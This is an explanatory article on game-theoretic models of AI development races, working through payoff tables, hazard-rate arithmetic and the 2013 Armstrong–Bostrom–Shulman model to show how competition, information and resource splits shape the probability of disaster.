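# AI race models in which competition determines the probability of disaster

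## What these models are and the terms they use

An AI race model is a game in the sense of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Several developers, which may be teams, companies or states, try to be first to build a powerful AI system. Each chooses how much care to take, and can go faster by taking less. Researchers use the model to study how these choices affect the probability of a disaster.

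The first of these models appeared in *Racing to the Precipice*, a short technical report from Oxford University by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In the model, each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and those choices determine the probability of disaster. The literature grew slowly for a decade, then quickly in 2025 and 2026.

The worry behind these models is that a country striving to reach artificial general intelligence first (AGI, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people) risks a race to the bottom on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) state this worry without mathematics in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A formal model also lets a reader work out how large the prize must be, or how mild the disaster, before racing becomes the sensible choice even for a developer that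 would rather nobody raced.

### Exogenous and endogenous probabilities

A disaster probability is exogenous if it comes from outside the model, like a forecaster's estimate of 10 percent, and nothing the players do can change it. An endogenous probability results from choices inside the model, so it changes when the rules of the game change, for instance when the prize shrinks, another competitor enters or a regulator caps everyone's speed. Someone can use an exogenous probability to judge whether AI is worth the gamble, but they need an endogenous one to work out whether a treaty would lower the risk.

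The LessWrong forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is near the exogenous end. Readers use a slider to set "P(Doom)", the probability p that a newly built superintelligence turns out misaligned and ruins both sides, and the type of game changes with it. Suppose winning is worth W, doom is worth −D, and nobody building is worth 0. A developer that builds while its rival holds back can expect (1 − p)W − pD, which falls below 0 once p exceeds W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10 percent, and above it each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The players respond to p but can influence the danger only by choosing whether to build.

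Most race models mix the two kinds of number, and it pays to check which is which.

### Two developers, four payoffs

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a payoff formula simple enough to work through by hand. Two developers, which are states in the paper, each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means putting safety first. A developer that pauses can still finish first, and its AI then causes no disaster. If a developer that raced finishes first, a disaster follows with probability 15 percent, which Roussel and colleagues chose in light of surveys of AI researchers.

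In this example, a safe win is worth 1 to a developer, a safe loss is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −1 to both developers. Losses to anyone else are not counted. The two developers are equally capable, so if they make the same choice, each finishes first half the time. If only one races, it finishes first 82 percent of the time, according to the formula with low technological uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale). A developer that races against a pausing rival therefore has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57. The other payoffs are calculated in the same way. The table gives one developer's payoff, followed by the probability of disaster.

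| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer pauses** | 0.50 (disaster 0%) | 0.06 (disaster 12%) |
| **Developer races** | 0.57 (disaster 12%) | 0.28 (disaster 15%) |

Game theorists predict what the two developers will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. If both pause, either can move from 0.50 to 0.57 by racing, so mutual pausing is not an equilibrium. If only one races, the other can move from 0.06 to 0.28 by racing too. If both race, either would drop from 0.28 to 0.06 by pausing. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, and the probability of disaster is 15 percent. Both developers would prefer the 0.50 of a mutual pause to the 0.28 they get, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

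If the disaster is three times as bad, at −3, racing against a pausing rival yields only 0.33, less than the 0.50 from a mutual pause, so mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium. Mutual racing remains one too, because a developer facing a racer still does slightly better by racing (−0.03) than by pausing (−0.19). Game theorists call this a coordination game. The payoffs alone no longer determine the endogenous probability of disaster, which is 0 or 15 percent depending on what each developer expects the other to do. Under these settings, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once a disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and mutual racing stops being an equilibrium only at about 8.9 times.

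Making defeat less bad also favors pausing. If the disaster payoff returns to −1 but a developer that loses without a disaster gets 0.3, a mutual pause is worth 0.65 to each developer and racing alone is worth 0.63. Mutual pausing is then an equilibrium again, even though the technology is just as dangerous.

The 15 percent risk is fixed in this example. The developers decide whether to take it, but they cannot reduce it to 5 percent by racing more carefully, whereas care varies continuously in the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a fixed loss with no separate probability in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. In their game, both countries lose a fixed amount c whenever either of them accelerates. They find the same two games, with a prisoner's dilemma when the expected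 gain from accelerating alone exceeds c and a coordination game when it is less than c.

### Externalities

When both developers race, both end up worse off because each ignores part of the harm its haste does to the other. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it.

The table shows two of them. When a developer starts racing while its rival pauses, its chance of finishing first rises from 50 to 82 percent, which adds 0.32 to its expected payoff. Racing also brings a 12 percent chance of disaster, which would turn its win of 1 into a loss of 1, and this risk subtracts 0.25. The net gain is 0.07, so the developer races. The rival's expected payoff falls by 0.44, of which 0.32 comes from its lower chance of winning and 0.12 from its share in any disaster. That 0.12 is the hazard externality, the part of the danger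 that a developer creates but does not count when deciding whether to race. If the developer had counted it, the gain of 0.07 would have become a loss of 0.05 and it would have kept pausing.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the same two pieces for any number of AI companies. One is the shared hazard: a disaster at any company wipes out the stakes of all, so with three equal companies, each takes into account only a third of the harm that its extra speed does to the group. The other is the contest for the prize. The distinction matters for remedies because making a developer responsible for the danger it creates would leave the contest in place.

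A probability can also be endogenous without any hazard externality. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), every unsafe choice raises a player's own risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The opponent bears none of this risk, so the chance to shift danger onto others can't explain why players make unsafe choices.

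### Hazard rates, and how to turn them into probabilities

In the two-developer example the danger arrives all at once, at the finish. Models that follow a race through time have to spread it over months or years, and for this they use a hazard rate: the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. If the rate at time t is λ(t), then

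H = ∫ λ(t) dt, and the probability of disaster is P = 1 − e^(−H).

Gan shows how to convert a hazard rate into a probability of disaster. A hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The probability of disaster is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. It is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no disaster has happened in earlier months.

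The correction hardly matters at this size, but it matters a great deal for larger hazards. A cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of disaster, and doubling the hazard to 2.77 raises the probability to 94 percent. Unlike probabilities, hazards can simply be added, so modellers work in hazards and convert to a probability at the end. For example, if two developers each create a hazard of 1 percent a month, the total is 2 percent a month, the cumulative hazard over a year is 0.24, and the probability of disaster is about 21 percent.

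By the same arithmetic, slowing down reduces danger only if it cuts the hazard rate by a larger factor than it lengthens the exposure, for example because safety research catches up in the meantime. Halving the rate and doubling the time, to 0.5 percent a month over 24 months, gives 0.12 again.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), the hazard rate λ is zero as long as the more advanced of two firms stays at or below a safety threshold, which rises steadily. λ is positive when that firm is above the threshold, and it does not fall as the firm moves further past it. Because the firms choose their speeds, they also choose the path of λ, so the probability of disaster is endogenous at every date.

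### What the models took from patent races

Economists had been using this mathematics for decades to study when inventions arrive. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays once, at the start, for research that finishes at a random date. The amount it pays sets its hazard rate of discovery, and the first firm to finish takes the whole prize. Loury found that more firms make the invention arrive sooner, even though each spends less. He also found that each firm spends more than would be best for the group, because it ignores how raising its own chance of winning lowers its rivals' chances. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) likewise linked the number of firms to the speed of research. In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that models of Loury's type barely describe a race, since a firm's past research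 has no effect on its present chance of discovery and nobody can pull ahead. In their model, experience accumulates. If the market cannot support two firms researching to the end, even a tiny head start then drives the follower out, unless the follower can leapfrog the leader, for example by reaching an intermediate breakthrough first. Harris and Vickers (1987) belongs to the same strand, in which firms watch one another's progress and try less hard when they fall behind.

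The AI models keep much of this, including the prize for finishing first, the Nash equilibrium in speeds or investments, and the focus on the number of competitors and the gaps between them. These models add the possibility that research itself harms everyone. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish their model from the earlier ones in the same way (Drew Fudenberg co-authored both the 1983 paper and the 2026 one). A firm that loses a patent race loses a prize and some money, and the public gets the invention sooner, so excess speed is mostly wasteful. When the hazard is shared, excess speed endangers the winner, the losers and people who never entered the race, though most of these games don't count the harm to that last group.

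### Growth and takeoff models

A separate literature studies how AI affects the economy and its own development. Growth models describe how AI changes economic output over time. Takeoff models describe how fast AI capability rises once AI systems speed up AI research. In the takeoff part of Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, and the same amount of it produces research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning. At full speed, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, and it covers the second half of the capability scale in only about three of those months. Unlike many race models, these models include a timeline and an account of why progress in one month makes the next month faster. But most of them do not include a disaster. When economists do include one, they usually leave the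 decision to a planner, a single decision-maker who chooses for everyone and has no rivals.

Each family of models supplies what the other lacks, which is a reason to join them. In a joined model, rivals would set the pace of a takeoff, the pace would set the hazard, and the hazard would affect what the rivals choose. Gan has built a model of this kind, tuned to reproduce a 75 percent probability of disaster when three companies race. That figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common rule, a limit on speed that binds every developer equally, the probability falls to 6 percent. Only the 6 percent is a result, and it depends on the same tuning. It remains an open question whether the two families can be joined in a way that produces a disaster probability without one being put in first.

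## The 2013 model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

The two-developer example fixed the risk from racing at 15 percent. In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, competition also determines the size of that risk. The model is a few pages of algebra and uses no data. Armstrong and colleagues consider its most surprising finding to be that the danger grows as developers learn more about their own and one another's abilities. Even within the model, this finding holds only in part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, shows that it weakens further when luck can decide who finishes first.

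### The rules of the race

In the model, n developers compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a number that combines its talent, knowledge and resources, and is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and μ. Each developer then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the one with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level and the losers' levels have no effect.

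A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if a disaster happens, whoever causes it, where e is the enmity between developers. At e = 0 a developer does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, at which a developer would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The number μ is the weight given to capability. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a developer's score, so the larger μ is, the less recklessness can make up for a lack of capability. When μ is 1, the least capable developer, taking no precautions, ties with the most capable developer taking all of them. When μ is 4, the capabilities of two developers differ by 1.33 on average, which is more than the 1 that a developer can gain by dropping every precaution.

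All developers choose their safety levels once, at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium for three cases, which differ in what the developers know about capabilities when they choose.

### When nobody knows any capability

In the no-information case, developers do not know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the actual situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew what people and resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. Since nothing distinguishes the developers, they all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n.

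To find that level, suppose one developer trims its safety by a tiny amount ε. It now overtakes any rival whose capability was ahead of its own by less than ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and watching a rival win is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win brings a gain of es. The trim also has a cost. With probability 1/n the developer would have won anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

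es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), or 1 if μ/(en) is larger than 1.

The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or 0 once μ is at least en.

With two developers, μ = 1 and e = 1, if both chose complete safety, each would win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.5. But a developer that alone lowered its safety to 0.99 would win about 51 percent of the time and expect about 0.505, so complete safety is not an equilibrium. The formula gives an equilibrium of s = 0.5, where each developer expects 0.25. Cutting safety by another 0.01 would lower a developer's expected payoff slightly, to 0.51 × 0.49. At this equilibrium, each developer expects half the payoff it would get under complete safety, with the same chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues compare the process to a ratchet, with each developer lowering its precautions a little in response to the others until none gains by going further.

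### When each developer knows only its own capability

In the private-information case, a developer knows its own capability, x, but only the range of its rivals' possible capabilities. Cutting safety hurts a developer only when it would have won anyway. A weak developer would rarely win without cutting safety, so it loses little by taking risks. More capable developers therefore choose more safety.

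The calculation follows the same steps as before. A developer with capability x wins if all n − 1 rivals have less, which happens with probability (x/μ)^(n−1). Multiplied by ε, this is the cost of a small trim in safety. The gain is larger than in the no-information case, because weaker developers take less care and so their scores lie closer to those of stronger ones. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, a trim of ε overtakes every rival whose capability is ahead by up to ε/(1 − s′). Setting gain equal to cost and simplifying gives

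e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′).

The solution is a straight line through zero:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

With two developers and e = 1, each developer chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. One with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1, and one with capability 0.8 chooses 0.4. The more capable developer always wins, even though it chooses a higher safety level.

For the total probability of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average 1 − s(x) over the possible capabilities of the winner. Writing K for en − e + 1, the capability at which a developer can afford complete safety, the result is

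P = 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ is less than K, and

P = K^n/((n + 1)μ^n) otherwise.

### When everyone knows every capability

In the public-information case, the only thing that matters is the leader's advantage over the developer in second place, Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. Suppose it chooses safety s. To overtake it, the second developer has to make up the gap out of its own precautions, by going just below s − Δ. It would then win for certain and expect s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as s − Δ is no larger than (1 − e)s, which is the same as saying that s is no larger than Δ/e. So the leader chooses

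s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. To win, the second developer would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 0.2. The leader can choose complete safety if its lead is 0.5 or more, and its safety is zero if it has no lead.

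Averaging over all possible leads gives

P = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is less than e.

If μ is e or more, the same formula applies with (μ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n) added to it.

### The three cases compared

The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 1.

| Developers | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
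| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The figures for private and public information match exactly at e = 1. With two developers and private information, the winner has an average capability of 2/3 and chooses half its capability as its safety, so its safety averages 1/3. With public information, the leader's safety equals its advantage, which also averages 1/3. The figures match for any number of developers at e = 1, as long as μ is no larger than 1.

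The directions in which these results move are more informative than the percentages themselves, which are not forecasts. The percentages are so high partly because, in the model, an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster. Yet making the technology less dangerous can even raise the probability of disaster. Suppose that an AI built without precautions causes a disaster 80 percent of the time, and that precautions reduce this figure in proportion. By the same reasoning as before, two developers with no information, μ = 1 and e = 1 now take half as many precautions, and the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 60 percent. They give up more safety to finish first because a careless win is more likely to turn out well, which makes winning more valuable.

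### Capability, enmity and the number of developers

Risk falls in all three cases as the weight of capability rises. The next table shows this for two developers at e = 1.

| Weight of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |

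When μ is near zero, skill hardly matters, and in the only equilibrium, developers take no precautions. A developer gains little by skimping on them when μ is large. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change μ much, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggest steering research toward approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

In the table, risk also falls much more slowly with public information than with private as μ increases. With private information, a disaster requires the winner to have low capability, so every developer must have low capability. For n developers, the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ^n. With public information, a disaster requires only that the second developer be close behind the first, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ.

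Lower enmity also reduces risk in every case. For two developers at μ = 1, cutting e from 1 to 0.1 lowers the probability of disaster from 50 percent to zero with no information and from 67 to 10 percent with public information. With private information, the probability falls only from 67 to 39 percent, and it never falls below 33 percent however small the enmity becomes. This is because even a developer that hardly minds losing wants to avoid a disaster, and taking more care might let a weaker rival that takes even less care win. The developer cannot rule this out because it cannot see how capable its rival is.

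Enmity covers more than hostility. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who model states, point out that losing can be bad for a state because the winner is a bitter rival or because the technology would greatly increase the winner's power. Two hostile states that are each developing a slightly better fighter jet have low enmity in this sense, since the loser's position barely changes. Armstrong and colleagues mostly propose improving relations between developers by building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. They add that developers who coordinate in these ways could also agree to leave the Nash equilibrium altogether.

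Adding developers usually raises the risk of disaster. When developers have no information about capabilities, each one is less likely to win in a larger field, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. When that information is public, a larger field narrows the gap between first and second place. In both cases, every added developer raises the risk, except in no-information races where the risk is zero to begin with.

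With private information, adding developers can lower the probability of disaster. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the probability is about 4.7 percent with two developers and about 4.0 percent with five. At μ = 2 it is higher with five developers, at 44 percent compared with 19 percent for two, and the reversal begins at a μ of about 3.8. Armstrong and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that only weak developers take risks when capabilities are private, and a large field is unlikely to have a weak winner. At μ = 4 this explanation is incomplete, because competition also makes every developer less careful. A developer needs a capability of 3 to choose complete safety in a field of five, compared with 1.5 in a field of two. The winner falls below this threshold 24 percent of the time with five developers and 14 percent of the time with two. But the winner among five usually falls short by only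 a little, and the chance of disaster is then 1 in 6 on average, compared with 1 in 3 when the winner among two falls short.

Despite this, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to merge rather than splitting them up. Splitting them would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about one another's capabilities. Researchers have since re-examined the effect of extra competitors using models in which safety and speed compete for resources differently.

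### Does information raise the risk?

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases as developers know more about their own and one another's capabilities. They call this an information hazard, a term Bostrom coined for harm that comes from true knowledge.

In the model, disaster is more likely when each developer knows only its own capability than when none knows any developer's capability. This holds for every number of developers, every μ and every enmity above zero. A weak developer that does not know it is weak has as much to lose from recklessness as any other. Once it finds out, it takes more risk, and stronger developers must then give up some safety to stay ahead of it. However, complete ignorance is the hardest case to find in practice. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on what real competitors know, since states are likely to have at least some understanding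 of how to build a new technology.

Knowledge of rivals' capabilities is another matter. At e = 1 it raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, it lowers the risk for two developers from 56 to 42 percent. Setting the two formulas equal shows where the order changes. For two developers with an enmity of up to about 0.62, public information is the more dangerous case only if

μ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e).

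At e = 0.5 the threshold is about 1.67, and at e = 0.1 it is about 4.1, so under a wide range of conditions friendly developers are safer when they share information. Armstrong and colleagues report this exception and base their advice on it. They recommend encouraging sharing when enmity and μ are both low, and secrecy when either is higher. They also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that developers need to reach agreements.

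The effect of making capabilities public depends on what the developers learn, which these averages don't show. Suppose two developers compete with μ = 1 and e = 1, and the leader's capability is 0.9. If capabilities are private, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.45 whatever its rival's capability. If they are public and the rival's capability is 0.1, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8. If the rival's capability is 0.85, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.05, and a disaster is almost certain. Publishing capabilities therefore makes the race much safer against the weaker rival but much more dangerous against the stronger one, and nobody could know which effect it would have without first learning the capabilities.

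### Races that luck can decide

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, even if the margin is one part in a million. This makes a close race with public information extremely dangerous, because a tiny cut in safety can decide the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule for a race between two states. If one state's score is ahead by d, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

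where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning at m = 1, 77 percent at m = 6 and 98 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's victory becomes certain and the 2013 model returns. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers are still searching among many possible approaches, and high when a technology improves on an existing one and the remaining steps are clear.

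The payoffs and the choice of safety are the same as before, so the effect of luck is easy to see for two equally capable states that know they are equal. In the 2013 model their safety would be zero. With luck in the race, balancing the gain and the cost of a small trim gives

s = 2/(em), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

At e = 0.9, both states choose complete safety as long as m is below about 2.2, because the outcome is then mostly luck and giving up safety gains them little. Their safety falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and to 0.11 at m = 20.

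Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that greater decisiveness raises the risk both with no information and with private information, unless the risk is zero. For public information, they prove only that the risk is higher when m is extremely large than when m is close to zero. In their simulations, this risk rises sharply with m, then declines slightly once m is above 20. They also confirm that the risk with no information is never higher than with private information, so the part of the original claim that concerns a developer's own capability still holds when luck is added.

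For μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues calculate that public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Making a race less decisive has two opposing effects. Weaker and less careful competitors win more often by luck, which adds to the risk, but all competitors gain less from cutting safety, so they take more care. When information is public, two close competitors become much more careful, because small differences in score were the reason they had cut safety so much. With private information, a weak competitor responds more slowly, and a lucky win by that competitor is still dangerous.

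The values in this calculation are almost exactly those at which the 2013 formulas make private and public information equally dangerous, at 49.5 percent each. The difference between the two cases must therefore nearly disappear again as m grows without limit, and secrecy has an advantage here only in races that are highly decisive but still depend partly on luck. The article's condition for the 2013 case also mistakenly has (e + 1)³ instead of (e + 1)². At e = 0.5, this would make the threshold for μ 2.42 instead of 1.67. The square is correct, because the original formulas already make private information safer at μ = 2, with a risk of 19 percent compared with 23 percent for public information. The error does not affect the broader result that the ranking changes with m.

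Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with four historical cases, one for each combination of a small or large gap and private or public capabilities.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | South Africa's nuclear weapons program (low risk) | The race for intercontinental missiles (high risk) |
| **Public capabilities** | The space race (high risk) | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (low risk) |

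In the missile race of the 1950s, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a large arsenal without demonstrating it. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, everyone could see the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite program low priority, then sped it up. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons program secret and assembled its first weapon in 1979 without setting off a race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up.

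These cases show the mechanism is plausible, but they are weak evidence for it. There is one case for each combination, and Emery-Xu and colleagues chose each one knowing how it had turned out. The main evidence of risk in the missile race is the number of missiles the United States built, which does not measure how much safety it gave up. South Africa also had a reason for secrecy that the model does not include, since it feared isolation or retaliation if others discovered the program.

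Their account of the atomic bomb is closer to the model's variables. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the remaining work would take. Spending on the bomb rose to 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944, and secrecy replaced publication. The physicist Edward Teller had privately urged a delay because he feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some remained worried until after the first test. On this reading, the race became more dangerous as its outcome depended less on luck.

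The practical advice is to share information about capabilities early, while progress is uncertain, and to be more careful about sharing it later. Following it requires knowing how decisive the AI race is, which Emery-Xu and colleagues concede is difficult to quantify. They also assume that both sides know m and that it stays constant throughout the race. They do not let states choose to reveal their capabilities or spy on each other, although they note that espionage probably sped up the Soviet bomb program by a year or two.

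### The premises of the model

When Armstrong and colleagues published the 2013 report as a journal article in 2016, they added a sentence to the abstract stating that its lessons apply only if the results persist in more realistic models. Several of the original report's premises limit what anyone can conclude from it.

Developers in the model make one choice and never revise it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the public-information case to study AI firms, calls the model a static game. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet by which developers might reach the equilibrium, but the equations contain no sequence of moves. A developer cannot become more careful after a warning sign, slow down because a rival has done so, or learn about its rivals by watching them. Such learning matters in models where capabilities stay hidden over a repeated race.

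In the model, there is a single winner, and only its AI can cause a disaster. Real races often involve many tests by several competitors. The United States, for example, failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 before it succeeded the following month. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore treat overall safety as a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. For two developers with no information, μ = 1, e = 1 and no luck in the race, reducing γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts equilibrium safety from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 75 percent. Each developer now gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. With private information, the loser's choice adds further danger because the loser tends to be the weaker and less careful developer. The original assumption that only the winner's safety matters therefore makes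 the race look safer.

In the model, safety always slows a developer down at the same rate. Raising s by 0.1 lowers its score by 0.1, however many precautions it has already taken. This leaves out precautions that don't slow development, and those that help a developer win by making its AI more useful. Developers also know exactly how much risk they are taking, so the model doesn't cover a developer that mistakenly believes its AI is safe.

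A disaster gives every developer a payoff of zero, so the winner suffers from its own recklessness as much as its rivals do. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this premise by letting states differ in how much a disaster would harm them. A state that fears disaster then takes less care when its rival fears it less. Neither model's payoffs include the effects on people outside the race.

The model also has no economy. The prize for a safe win is always 1, however many competitors there are and however long they take to finish. Developers cannot sell an early system to pay for a better one, or invest to raise their capability, which chance has already set. No time passes in the model, so delay carries no penalty and a faster race brings no earlier benefits. The model can be used to study how rivalry changes the risk of building a powerful AI, but not to weigh that risk against what people would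 gain from having the AI sooner.

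## How safety competes with speed for resources, and the effect of more competitors

In the 2013 model, more safety lowers a developer's score, and the developer cannot increase its capability. In later models, developers divide a budget of money or computing power ("compute") between going faster and making their AI safer. Researchers can use these models to study what happens when compute gets cheaper or when two developers merge.

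Both kinds of model assume that making AI safer slows development. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* reasons that technical standards slow a firm down because they are costly to implement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not even in a racer's own interest, but it shares the central assumption that racers give up some safety for a competitive advantage. This assumption is plausible for some precautions and false for others.

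### Splitting a fixed pool among more developers

In a simplified race, each of n developers has the same budget and spends a share x of it on speed and the rest on safety. A developer's chance of finishing first is proportional to what it spends on speed, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability equal to the winner's x. Each developer values winning without a disaster at 1 and any other outcome at 0.

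If one developer raises its x by 1 percent, its chance of winning rises by (n − 1)/n percent, and the chance that its win is safe falls by x/(1 − x) percent. In equilibrium these are equal, which gives

x = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

Now suppose the whole industry has 90 units of compute, however many developers share it. Two developers use a total of 30 units for speed, three use 36 and five use 40. The probability of disaster is 33 percent with two developers, 40 percent with three and 44 percent with five. A single developer would use none for speed, since the only benefit of speed in this example is beating competitors.

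*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reaches the same conclusion with a richer model. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves part of the pool from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. As in Loury's patent races, each firm tries to outpace the others and ignores the harm its speed does to them.

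In practice the pool of resources is seldom fixed, because a new developer usually brings new investors. The newcomer probably still reduces safety, since in the simplified race the share spent on speed rises with the number of developers, whatever the size of their budgets. But safety may also depend on the amount each developer spends on it, in which case a well-funded newcomer does less harm than a breakup of existing firms.

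### Racing for a prize with negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for a firm only below a critical market size. Above that size, the risk of disaster makes the expected payoff negative, but the firms race anyway.

A developer can prefer to race even when reaching AGI first has a negative expected payoff. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to a developer, a safe loss is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −3 to every developer, including any that dropped out. Reaching AGI first then has a negative expected payoff once the risk of disaster exceeds 25 percent. At a risk of 40 percent, the expected payoff is 0.6 − 1.2, or −0.6. But if a rival gets there first with the same risk, the developer's expected payoff is −1.2. The possible disaster lowers its expected payoff by 1.2 in both cases, so the developer does better by racing for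 the 60 percent chance of a safe win. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

The harm from a disaster fully cancels out of a developer's decision to stay or leave only if someone else is certain to reach AGI, and with the same risk. A developer reduces the danger by leaving if its exit would delay AGI by several years, or if it is much more careless than its rivals. A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals has a further reason to stay, and developers may be inclined to think this about themselves. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, similarly argues that such a race ends only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves, and he derives how much private liability that would take.

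Bueno de Mesquita offers the result as an explanation of why some leaders of AI companies warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building AI. A rule that binds every company would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety. Their behavior is also consistent with less flattering explanations, such as that an established company expects regulation to burden smaller rivals more.

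### When extra resources help

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of disaster when the number of firms is below the critical market size, but raises it when the number is above. Dziuda attributes the reduction in risk to firms being able to pursue both safety and capability.

Impatience is a likely reason for the change of sign. When the race has a positive expected payoff, firms lose value by waiting, which gives them an incentive to put more into speed. Extra resources shorten the wait and weaken this incentive, leaving more for safety. When the expected payoff is negative, firms benefit from delay, so they hold back a little on speed. Extra resources shorten the possible delay, so firms have less reason to hold back.

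A tax on compute could therefore backfire in an industry with two or three developers and help in one with many. Dziuda suggests first limiting the number of competitors, then supporting those that remain.

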